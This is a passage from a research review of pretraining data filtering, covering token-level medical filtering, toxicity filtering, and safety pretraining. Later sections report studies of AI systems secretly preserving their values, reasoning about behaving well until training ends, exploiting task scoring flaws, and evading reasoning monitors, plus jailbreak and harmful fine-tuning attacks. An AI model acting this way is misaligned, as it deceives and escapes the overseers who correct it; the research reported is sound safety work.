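The main argument for filtering tokens instead of whole documents is that medical text is scattered across documents. According to the token classifier, about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. The remaining 40% or so contained a little medical text, like a gardening page with a sentence about salmonella. A document filter has to either keep that sentence or remove the whole page. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half the tokens in those documents were medical according to the SAE labels.

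Small fragments of training data can affect what a model learns to do. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2's training data was English with occasional French quotations, yet users could get some basic French out of the model.

### How SAE latents label tokens

Labeling millions of single tokens by hand would be impractical, so the researchers used an existing SAE for Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 latents at layer 31. They chose a late layer because its latents seemed to separate medicine from biology better. The labeling had four steps:

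1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each latent, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the description was medical.
2. The researchers discarded latents whose descriptions scored poorly on a test of accuracy. This left 600 medical latents.
3. They labeled a token medical if at least two of these latents were 4 or more standard deviations above their mean activation.
4. They extended the label to any neighboring token that activated at least one medical latent at all, and repeated this until nothing changed.

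Step 3 requires two latents because a single latent is unreliable. Some of the 600 are very broad, such as one for references to health and medical information, and could activate on a biochemistry passage. Others are narrow, such as one for research on a single drug, Galafold.

Step 4 extends labels from keywords to the words around them. In "insert the catheter", the word "catheter" might strongly activate two medical latents, which is enough to label it by itself. The word "the" might weakly activate only one, but it gets a label because its neighbor has one. On the next pass, "insert" can be labeled in the same way. The researchers chose these thresholds mostly by looking at the results, and the labels still contained errors.

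### Why the SAE labels only a sample

Running Gemma over the whole corpus would have taken more compute than training even the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Gemma, with 9 billion parameters, would therefore have needed about 18 billion operations per token, compared with about 11 billion to train the largest model. Rathi and Radford also cite evidence that simple probes classify text better than SAEs do.

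They therefore used the SAE to label a sample of 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic papers and the rest web pages. They then trained a linear probe on 8.2 million tokens from the sample, half of them medical. The probe needed activations from some other model, and the choice of that model made a considerable difference. The F1 score in this table combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect:

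| Model that supplies the activations | Parameters | F1 on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model | 395 million | 0.812 |
| A small model of a similar type, trained on FineWeb-Edu | 65 million | 0.834 |
| A forward and a backward model, trained on FineWeb-Edu | 2 × 61 million | 0.880 |
| The same pair, with half its training text from PubMed | 2 × 61 million | 0.877 |
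| A larger pair | 2 × 113 million | 0.885 |
| The final pair | 2 × 224 million | 0.894 |

An ordinary language model processes text from left to right, so its activation for "virus" can't reflect a later word such as "firewall" or "fever". The researchers trained a second model to process text from right to left and gave the probe activations from both models. ModernBERT also uses context from both sides, but it is trained to fill in blanks, which the researchers believe produces activations less suited to a simple probe.

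They conclude that small, specialized models beat large, general ones. The best support for this in the table is the pair of 61-million-parameter models, which scored 0.880 with less than a third of ModernBERT's parameters. The final pair doesn't support it, because it has slightly more parameters in total than ModernBERT. The biggest improvement came from using two models that process text in opposite directions. Adding medical papers to their training text helped slightly on a validation set made up mostly of papers, but not on web pages.

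The final pair requires about 0.9 billion operations per token, or 8% of the compute for training the 1.8-billion-parameter model. For a model like Beam, which uses 23.4 billion parameters per token, the same pair would add about 0.6% to the training compute.

### Masking, removal and document filtering

Rathi and Radford compared three ways of using the classifiers. In the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and drove home", for example, the probe might mark "inserted the catheter" as medical.

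Loss masking keeps the sentence intact but leaves the marked tokens out of the training objective:

loss = −Σ (1 − mₜ) log p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 1 if that token is medical and 0 otherwise. The model still processes "catheter" as context for predicting "drove home", so it may learn something about what a catheter is.

Token removal, the stricter version, also replaces each marked token with a placeholder. This prevents the model from seeing the marked tokens even as context, but the model must then predict the rest of the text from a context with gaps.

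Document filtering deletes a whole page if a separate document classifier flags it. That classifier used the same pair of models, with labels from Claude Sonnet 4, and reached an F1 of 0.941. It was more accurate at its own task than the token classifier but made a less effective filter. Classifying a page as medical is easier than classifying individual words, but it is less useful when most pages mix medical and non-medical text.

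To compare the methods fairly, the researchers filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens and trained a 521-million-parameter model on each resulting dataset. At any given loss on medical text, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology text.

### What the 7,000-fold slowdown means

The researchers then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on each kind of filtered data. They expressed the damage as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train a filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size.

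Training tokens increased in proportion to parameters, so compute rose roughly with the square of model size. Under this scaling, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, while the model trained on filtered documents did about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million.

The 7,000-fold slowdown figure is probably imprecise, because it seems to require extending the curve below the smallest model in the main series. That model has 61 million parameters and took about 900 times less compute to train than the largest. Making up for the missing text could also take far more than 7,000 times the compute, because filtered models improved more slowly on medicine as they grew.

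Loss on medical text also favors masking, because masking directly prevents a model from learning to predict medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore tested the largest models on exam questions. After training to answer multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no visible effect on other subjects. On the US exam and another medical test, the models trained with token filtering scored lower than the one trained with document filtering.

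The gap between the methods was larger on open-ended questions. Claude Sonnet 4 graded answers to common health searches. The paper reports in one place that token filtering made correct answers 10 times rarer, and in another that it made them up to 20 times rarer. The model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism in adults. When asked to distinguish a cold from Covid, it described both in terms of temperatures below freezing.

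These answers show that the models lack the knowledge but respond as if they had it. A filtered model could give a fluent but nonsensical answer to a user's question about chest pain, so developers would still need to train it to decline such questions.

### Training the knowledge back in

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on a subject its developer left out of the training data. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models on medical papers from PubMed until each one predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. For each model, they chose the learning rate that reached this level fastest.

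RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), an alternative to filtering, changes a finished model by pushing its activations on medical text toward a random vector while keeping its activations on other text close to their original values. RMU initially raised the loss on medical text more than filtering did, to three times the loss with token removal. But most of this increase disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

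Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, rebuilt both kinds of filter and got a smaller advantage for tokens. They also tested a method of their own, which uses the rejected documents instead of just discarding them. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes the most clearly medical documents less likely. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters. The loss columns show how much worse each model predicted the correct answers to exam questions before fine-tuning, compared with an unfiltered model:

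| Method | Tokens needed to undo it | Added loss, medicine | Added loss, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 150,000 | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Token removal | 230,000 | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression steps | 2,090,000 | 4.09 | 0.59 |

In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, token removal took about twice as many tokens to undo as document filtering, whereas Rathi and Radford's figures imply a factor of nearly nine. Glarou and Jaggi's stronger document filter may explain part of the difference. It removed a fifth of the corpus, enough to catch 99% of medical documents, while Rathi and Radford used the threshold that best balanced precision and recall. The two studies also differed in model size and training methods.

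In the last two columns, token removal damaged medicine more than document filtering did, but it also damaged biology more in about the same proportion, roughly three to one in both cases. It was therefore no more selective in this comparison, which complicates the case for filtering tokens. However, Glarou and Jaggi tested only one setting of each filter at this size, so Rathi and Radford's sweep over many thresholds is better evidence about selectivity.

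All the amounts in the table are tiny. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, and even the two million needed to undo the suppression steps were only 0.01% of that model's pretraining data. Part of the quick recovery may be superficial, because fine-tuning on PubMed also teaches the style of a medical abstract, and the unfiltered model used for comparison wasn't fine-tuned this way. A filtered model could therefore match the unfiltered model's loss before matching its medical knowledge. Even so, filtering at this scale only slows down someone who has the missing text and modest computing resources.

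### Why filtering looks both stronger and weaker with scale

Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on medicine, but they needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up by fine-tuning. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, offer an explanation for both trends. They trained models on chess games while masking the loss on every reply to a check, much as Rathi and Radford masked medical tokens. They measured how strongly each model preferred moves that escape check to moves that leave the king in danger.

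Suppose a model keeps a fraction f of the training signal for this skill, and let τ be the contribution of all its other training, measured relative to the skill's own examples. Marosi and Antal found that the odds of a legal move, compared with those of a fully trained model at the same general level, are approximately

(f + τ) / (1 + τ).

Early in training, τ was about 0.15, so a model with none of the skill's examples (f = 0) had about 13% of the fully trained model's odds. Later, τ fell to about 0.015, which reduced that share to 1.5%. The filtered model kept improving, but the fully trained model gained more from the skill's own examples, so the gap widened.

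Meanwhile, general progress made the missing skill easier to learn. When the researchers restored the masked replies late in training, the chess models needed less than 1% of the tokens a new model would have needed. The result was similar for a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust. After the researchers restored the full data, it closed half the accuracy gap with 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level.

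The formula fits chess well, and also knowledge of capital cities in a 7-billion-parameter model. Other skills needed additional fitted parameters, so the formula may not describe medicine accurately. But the comparison with unlearning favors filtering, because chess models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had learned it and then lost it.

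### How much do labeling errors matter?

Rathi and Radford tested this by randomly flipping some of their best classifier's labels before filtering. The classifier already disagreed with the SAE labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping a tenth of its labels would raise that to about 19%. In models of up to 521 million parameters, small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but each further increase had a smaller effect.

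The chess formula may explain why the first errors do so much harm. Late in training, with τ at 0.015, a perfect filter leaves 1.5% of the full odds, while one that misses a tenth of the examples leaves about 11%. Early in training, missing a tenth raises that share only from 13% to 22%. If medicine works similarly, missed examples do more harm as the model gets better.

Random flips are artificial errors, though, because they let through central medical facts as often as borderline ones. A real classifier makes more mistakes on borderline text, which may teach less medicine, but it can also miss an entire topic that its training sample barely covered. The experiment doesn't show which effect matters more.

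A developer with a mediocre classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, which removes more medical text but also more non-medical text. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter, for example, would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus at the threshold with the best F1. At the lower threshold they used, it left only 1%, but more than half of the documents it removed were not medical.

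Rathi and Radford found that the trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge improves with scale. An aggressive filter removes almost all medical text but leaves much of the rest, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from it. Aggressive filtering also lowered performance in all areas, so it suits developers with spare compute and text.

Filtering also has to start early. Masking that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than masking from the start. The researchers suggest that a developer could use this to make two versions of a model without two complete training runs. The developer could train a filtered model for the public, then add the missing text late in training to make a version for vetted scientists.

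### Are the SAE labels necessary?

Rathi and Radford also tried simpler labels. They had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whole sentences or documents, gave each token the label of its sentence or document, and trained token probes on the result. Many of these labels must be wrong, since every "the" in a medical document counts as medical. Yet the probes were only slightly worse at matching the SAE labels, and the filters built from them were only slightly less effective, although the difference grew with model size.

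This works because label errors that follow no pattern in the activations tend to cancel. The word "the" appears in medical and other documents alike, while "catheter" appears mostly in medical ones, so a linear probe can learn the difference. In a related test, a probe on a large pair of models was trained on labels from a much weaker probe and became more accurate than its teacher. Document classifiers trained the same way became less accurate than their teachers.

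Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from judging tokens with a probe on good activations. The SAE's labels were somewhat better, but labels from a model that simply read the text were usable. This matters because an SAE may have too few relevant latents for subjects more specialized than medicine. Rathi and Radford didn't compare their filter with a keyword list, or with labels from a language model that judged each token directly, so its advantage over the best text-based method is unknown.

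### Being about medicine and teaching medicine

The probe detects whether a token is about medicine, but the researchers wanted to remove tokens that make a model better at medicine. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a token can meet either description without meeting the other. The word "hospital" in a news story about parking fees is arguably medical but teaches a model almost no medicine. A statistics lesson on false positives, or a veterinary page on antibiotic doses, could improve a model's answers to medical questions without being labeled medical.

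Chess provides a clean example of the second kind. Marosi and Antal trained models only on games without checks. When these models first faced a check, their highest-ranked legal reply matched the human player's move in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models. The filtered models put a lot of probability on illegal moves, but they had learned to choose among the legal ones from games that a perfect subject filter would have kept.

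A developer could widen the filter to remove related material too. In the chess experiments, the researchers also withheld training on positions where a careless move would expose the king. This reduced the contribution of other data by 63%, compared with 19% or 33% when they withheld random groups of positions. Related data therefore accounted for much, but far from all, of that contribution. But for biological weapons, the related material is ordinary biology, which developers want to keep.

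Rathi and Radford suggest filtering tokens by their influence on the model instead of by their subject. Coalson and colleagues did this for toxic language, but the method takes far more compute than running a small probe. Removing every token that helps with medicine could also harm the model's ability in biology more than filtering with the probe does, because many of the same tokens help with both.

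### From medicine to dangerous subjects

Medicine makes up a large part of educational web text, and 600 SAE latents and millions of labeled tokens were enough to cover it well. Text on a weapons subject would be much rarer. Suppose one token in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Then at least 99% of the tokens it flags are harmless. Losing 1% of the corpus is acceptable, but the loss would fall mostly on neighboring sciences.

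The tests also mostly measured factual knowledge, such as which drug treats a condition. Helping someone build a weapon involves planning, troubleshooting and combining information from several fields, and a model could learn these skills from text that no filter would flag.

Scale is the larger uncertainty. Rathi and Radford trained their largest model on about 36 billion tokens, and Beam's corpus is about 650 times larger. If a tenth of that corpus were medical and a filter missed only 1% of it, Beam would still train on about 24 billion medical tokens, two-thirds as many as Rathi and Radford's model saw in total. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might stop becoming more effective as models grow. A capable enough model could learn a subject from the few examples that slip through, or from documents it finds with a search tool.

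Their labels also came from models far more capable than the ones they trained. A developer building the most capable model in the world has no better model to label its data. The experiments with coarse and weak labels suggest lacking one may not be a serious obstacle to recognizing a text's subject. It could be a bigger obstacle to recognizing which harmless-looking text would teach a dangerous skill.

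## What happens when toxic and harmful text is left out of pretraining

Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text so that their models would know less about medicine, but developers who filter out insults, slurs and threats usually want a better-behaved model. A model that sees little toxic text in pretraining writes less of it. However, it may also be worse at recognizing toxicity, and any remaining toxicity may be harder to correct in later training. The main experiments on this question selected text with keyword lists and classifiers rather than model internals. They are still relevant to activation-based filters because they show what a model loses when the text is removed, however it was found.

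### Recognizing, refusing and steering

The debate often runs together three abilities that researchers measure in different ways.

Recognition is the ability to tell a toxic comment from a harmless one. Researchers measure it by fine-tuning a model on labeled comments and testing it on new ones, or by training a probe on the model's activations and checking the probe's accuracy.

Refusal, in the broad sense, means not producing bad content. To test a model without chat training, researchers give it the beginning of a text and score its continuation, usually with the Perspective API, an online service that rates how likely a comment is to be toxic. To test a chat model, they send it harmful requests and measure the share it complies with, called the attack success rate.

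Steerability is how much a deliberate intervention reduces the bad output, and how much it degrades the model in other ways. The intervention can be a polite instruction, further training, or activation steering, which shifts the model's activations away from a toxicity direction as it generates text. Researchers usually measure this degradation by the rise in loss on ordinary text.

A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, it might recognize every slur and still write them, or write none until a prompt contains a few.

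### Less toxic output, weaker recognition

The best-known early evidence comes from Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4, a large collection of web pages, after removing documents whose Perspective toxicity score exceeded a threshold. The mildest filter removed 2% of the data and the strictest 39%. An inverse filter removed the least toxic 8%.

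Stricter filtering made the models less likely to write toxic text and worse at recognizing it. Models trained with the inverse filter, which removes the least toxic text instead, recognized it best on every dataset tested.

The models' ability to recognize toxic text may have declined only modestly. In a related experiment, Longpre and colleagues removed whole sources from the Pile, another large training corpus. Removing its books, which made up 7% of the data and were its most toxic part, reduced toxic output by 6.2% and recognition by only 1.3%. But they measured recognition after fine-tuning each model on labeled comments, which could have restored some of the lost ability, so the test could understate how much a model had lost before fine-tuning.

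Toxicity filtering also lowered scores on unrelated questions, by an average of 2.7% with the strictest filter. Longpre and colleagues note that having less data may have caused the drop, but the inverse filter also removed data and raised the average by 1.7%, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. The kind of text removed probably matters too. The Pile's books contain a lot of profanity and sex but are also among its best-written text, so a toxicity filter removes novels along with abuse.

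### Who disappears from the data

Filters can also change how often certain groups of people appear in the data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and ran seven filters on samples of web text. They matched names in the text to Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender and origin.

A widely used list of forbidden words removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. It removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonized countries or minorities, it removed 3% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. A toxicity classifier used for one of the Olmo training sets removed far less text but had a similar bias, removing 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men. The Perspective API, at a strict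 threshold, removed about 0.1% of mentions for every group.

Pornography explains some of the difference. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common before filtering. Removing such text may be reasonable, but it takes out more mentions of women than of men.

Filtering had little effect on the overall gender balance. By Stranisci and Hardmeier's figures, women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the word list, the filter most biased against women. The imbalance already present in the unfiltered text was much larger than this change. However, the method counts only people with a Wikidata entry, so it can't show whether a filter removes ordinary people's writing. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites two earlier studies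 that found that removing toxic text marginalizes dialects and mentions of minority identities.

The filters also flagged different text as harmful. Another classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Olmo classifier flagged. One list of hate terms often matched the phrase "married to". A filter that uses a model's activations could have its own biases, depending on the examples that define its direction. A developer could check for them in the same way, by counting who appears in the deleted text.

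### Adding 4chan on purpose

Longpre and colleagues' results suggest a tradeoff between making a model politer and making it better at recognizing abuse. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that later training changes this tradeoff, because developers should find it easier to suppress toxicity in a model that represents it clearly.

Their argument starts from the limited room in a model's activations. A model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the directions for different concepts must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

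Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the one for informal speech. Moving an activation 10 units away from toxicity then also moves it 8 units away from informality. With an overlap of 0.4, the side effect is only 4 units.

To see how training data affects entanglement, Li and colleagues trained tiny models that had to represent 12 patterns using activations of only four numbers. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others. As they became more common, their entanglement fell toward the average.

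The researchers then trained versions of Olmo with a billion parameters, each of them twice. They kept the amount of text from C4 fixed and varied how many posts they added from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussions. These posts made up between 0% and 25% of each version's data.

In these larger models, the researchers trained a probe for toxicity on each of the 384 attention heads, the units that make up the model's attention layers. With 25% 4chan data, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and more heads had very accurate probes, which matters because the researchers steer only the 30 best heads. These results show that toxicity became easier to detect in the activations. The claim that it also became less entangled relies on the tiny models, because the researchers did not measure entanglement in the larger ones.

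### What the toxic data bought, and what it cost

This table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100. Toxigen contains statements about minorities and people with disabilities, and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) contains unfinished text that tends to get toxic continuations:

| Intervention | C4 only: Toxigen | C4 only: RTP | C4 only: loss | 10% 4chan: Toxigen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
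|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Polite instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

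Adding 4chan data made the model more toxic without an intervention, but with any of the interventions, it was less toxic than the model trained only on C4. Steered models were least toxic when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. Above that share, their toxicity rose again, though it stayed below that of the C4-only model. The models' ability to recognize toxicity kept improving up to 25%, so a model that recognizes toxicity better is not always easier to steer away from it.

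Strong steering also raised the 4chan model's loss more, by 0.61 compared with 0.28 for the C4 model. One would expect the opposite if the toxicity direction overlapped less with everything else in the 4chan model. A fairer comparison matches the two models by loss instead of steering strength. The 4chan model with medium steering had a loss of 2.85, close to the C4 model's 2.88 with strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The advantage of the 4chan data is more convincing with weak steering.

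The DPO results are the most relevant for most developers, because DPO is an ordinary part of training and requires no intervention while the model generates text. After DPO, the 4chan model's toxicity on RTP was less than half that of the C4 model, at almost the same loss. SFT produced only a small difference.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 adversarial prompts. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the C4 model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. The difference of 15 prompts could be due to chance. The strongly steered 4chan model was also worse at writing in general, so some attacks may have failed for that reason.

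C4 is unusually clean and 4chan is unusually toxic. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes a corpus in which about 4% of the samples had a toxicity score above 0.5 before any filtering. A developer who starts with ordinary web text therefore already has some toxic data, and these results support keeping some of it more than they support adding 4chan.

### Labels and rewriting

A developer can also keep toxic text and mark it as toxic. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* proposed marking each sample with either a numerical toxicity score or a plain sentence stating whether it is toxic. When the model is in use, the developer starts the prompt with the label for non-toxic text.

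Li and colleagues included both methods in their comparison. The labels roughly halved toxicity on Toxigen, from 41.4 to 22.0 with scores and 19.0 with sentences, but lowered it by at most three points on RTP. The 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic on both tests and had a lower loss.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, went further and rewrote harmful text. They had a language model grade a sample of web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then used those grades to develop classifiers for the rest. They treated the text according to its score:

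- They kept text with a score of 0 as it was.
- They had a language model rewrite text with scores from 1 to 3 so that it explained the subject responsibly. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
- They turned text with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses and explains why. They also rewrote these dialogues as educational articles about ethics.

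The full method also inserts a special warning token at random places in unsafe text. As the model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to that token. The model thus learns from harmful text during pretraining, and the search uses what it learned to avoid producing more.

### What filtering alone did

Maini and colleagues tested the steps one at a time on models with 1.7 billion parameters. Each model went through pretraining and then fine-tuning that included examples of refusal. After this, all the models they tested refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on grade-school math problems to see whether the refusals would last. The attack success rates are from after that last step:

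| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |
| Full method, with warning tokens and search | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model's refusals slightly less durable. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never processed unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. The result fits that explanation, but a difference of five percentage points is not large. Keeping only text that scored 0 is also an extreme filter. It removes mildly sensitive pages as well as the worst ones, and Maini and colleagues warn that the model may lose a lot of factual knowledge as a result.

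The later rows of the table don't isolate the difference between deletion and context, because each step also adds training data. The clearest case is the refusal dialogues, which show an assistant turning down harmful requests, the same behavior the test measures. Adding the rewritten text is the most informative step for this debate, since it brings back sensitive subjects without showing refusals in dialogue. It lowered the attack success rate by about 10 points.

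When the researchers used the warning token only in fine-tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded after the math training, compared with about 8% when they had used it since pretraining. This suggests that a label works better if the model learns it together with the text rather than afterward.

O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on two of these models, one trained on ordinary data and one on filtered data. In one attack, they fine-tuned the models on 3,900 examples of complying with harmful requests. The filtered model and its variants were only slightly more resistant to this. In another, they filled the prompt with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before making a new request. The filtered models were, on average, much more vulnerable to this attack.

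A developer can't rely on filtering to make refusals robust. Circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's activations on harmful text, was effective in the same tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can't reliably suppress propensities such as toxicity or compliance, because these require no precise knowledge. They caution that results from models this small may not apply to the largest ones.

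### Text about misbehaving AI

Pretraining data also contains a lot of text about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on deceptive models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model behave worse when told it is an AI assistant.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered version, they removed most discussion of AI and any negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, about 9% of the pretraining data. For two other versions, they kept all the data and added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AI systems in difficult situations, behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

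The test put each model in a situation such as designing its own successor and offered two options. One followed the developers' goals, and the other served the AI's own interests, for example by secretly preserving its values. The researchers wrote the synthetic documents to match a set of questions based on articles. They wrote none for a second set, based on textbooks. These are the shares of bad choices before any chat training:

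| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering alone helped, unlike in Maini and colleagues' experiment. Adding good examples helped much more, and combining them with the filter worked about as well as adding them alone. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, much as Maini and colleagues' rewritten pages keep a disturbing subject but explain what is wrong with it.

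Part of the improvement on the article questions may come from practice, because each question had about 2,800 matching documents. The textbook questions are a better test, and the improvement on them was nearly as large. However, the same language model wrote both sets of questions, and choosing the better of two described actions is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

The effect of the good examples persisted through SFT and DPO. After this training, with a system prompt asking for good behavior, the unfiltered model made the bad choice 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples 9% of the time. The model trained on extra stories of bad behavior started out worse than the unfiltered one but ended up better. Tice and colleagues suggest that strengthening a bad behavior early can make it easier for later training to target, which resembles what Li and colleagues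 found with 4chan.

The good examples also worked when they came late. A model that got them only in the last 1% of pretraining made the bad choice 15.2% of the time after SFT and DPO, compared with 13.2% for a model that had them throughout. This is a practical advantage over filters for knowledge, which Rathi and Radford found much less effective when filtering started late. The good examples lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

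Tice and colleagues found that the good examples helped in some ways but did not prevent emergent misalignment. The researchers trained only one model per condition because each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

Preliminary experiments by Anthropic support the idea that descriptions can change behavior. The company trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude exploits flaws in how its tasks are scored, without showing examples of it doing so. The training made this behavior more or less common, depending on what the documents claimed.

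### Leaving out how models are trained and tested

Some text about AI might be risky because a misbehaving model could use it, even if it contains no bad behavior to imitate. For example, a description of how a company monitors its models' reasoning could help a model avoid detection. An undated forum post, *the case for removing alignment and ml research*, proposed leaving out documents about how models work internally and how researchers detect misaligned ones. The crudest version of this proposal would drop the main alignment forums and most machine learning papers. The post argues that this would improve safety with almost no loss of general ability.

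In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, Cam Tice (2026) makes the narrower proposal that developers of potentially dangerous models filter out details of particular training environments, tests and monitoring methods. Tice argues that this is technically feasible and could help developers keep catching alignment failures in the near future.

The proposal responds to recent observations of models thinking about their own training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely later, even though nothing in the test mentioned training. In the paper's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that its developers would approve of. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave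 well until training is over.

Tice says that the case for filtering relies heavily on intuitions and conceptual arguments, and that experiments are under way. One reason for doubt is that this reasoning may have developed during reinforcement learning, which is Højmark and Newman's best guess. If so, removing documents from pretraining might take away some details without stopping the reasoning. A model can also work out a good deal about a test from the test itself. And a model that knows little about monitoring would be less useful to researchers who want its help in improving monitoring.

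The proposal also differs from the experiments with stories about AI. Those stories influence how a model tends to behave, and Tice and colleagues found that adding good ones worked better than removing text. A password or the design of a particular test is a fact, and adding moral context doesn't make a model forget it. Filtering is therefore more promising for such facts than for fiction about evil computers.

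### Deleting text or keeping it with context

The experiments suggest that models behave better when some harmful text is kept and given context, but they don't prove that the context is responsible. Maini and colleagues added rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, and Tice and colleagues added millions of synthetic documents. A stricter test would train one model on harmful passages with explanations and another on the same number of harmless passages about related subjects. If both models improved equally, the extra good examples would explain the benefit.

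Labels also carry a risk, because a model that has learned which text follows the label "toxic" can produce it when a user supplies that label. A company can prevent this while it controls the prompt, but not once people have downloaded the model. Users of an open-weight model can also leave out steering. Without steering, Li and colleagues' 4chan model was more toxic than the one trained on clean text, so their approach suits developers who keep control of the model or who rely on DPO.

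The results for small models may also not apply to large ones. Li and colleagues' best mixture contained roughly two billion tokens of 4chan posts. A corpus the size of Olmo 3's would contain about the same amount of toxic text if one token in 3,000 were still toxic after filtering. If a model needs a certain amount of toxic text to represent toxicity well, large models will probably get enough even after careful filtering, and the harm that Longpre and colleagues found might mostly disappear. If the share of toxic text matters instead, the problem could remain at any size. Training models of several sizes with the same share of toxic text, and then with the same amount, would help settle this.

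## What happens when dangerous knowledge is left out of pretraining

Developers remove dangerous knowledge from pretraining data only to keep the model ignorant of it, whereas they remove toxic text to change how the model behaves, with mixed results. Two studies have tested removing text related to biological and other weapons. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and also tested whether a model can recognize and refuse questions about a subject it never learned.

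### Filtering biology out of a larger model

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, about four times the parameters and 15 times the text of Rathi and Radford's largest model. They wanted to keep out facts, mostly from virology and genetics, that are fairly harmless in themselves but overlap with what someone would need to know to build a biological weapon.

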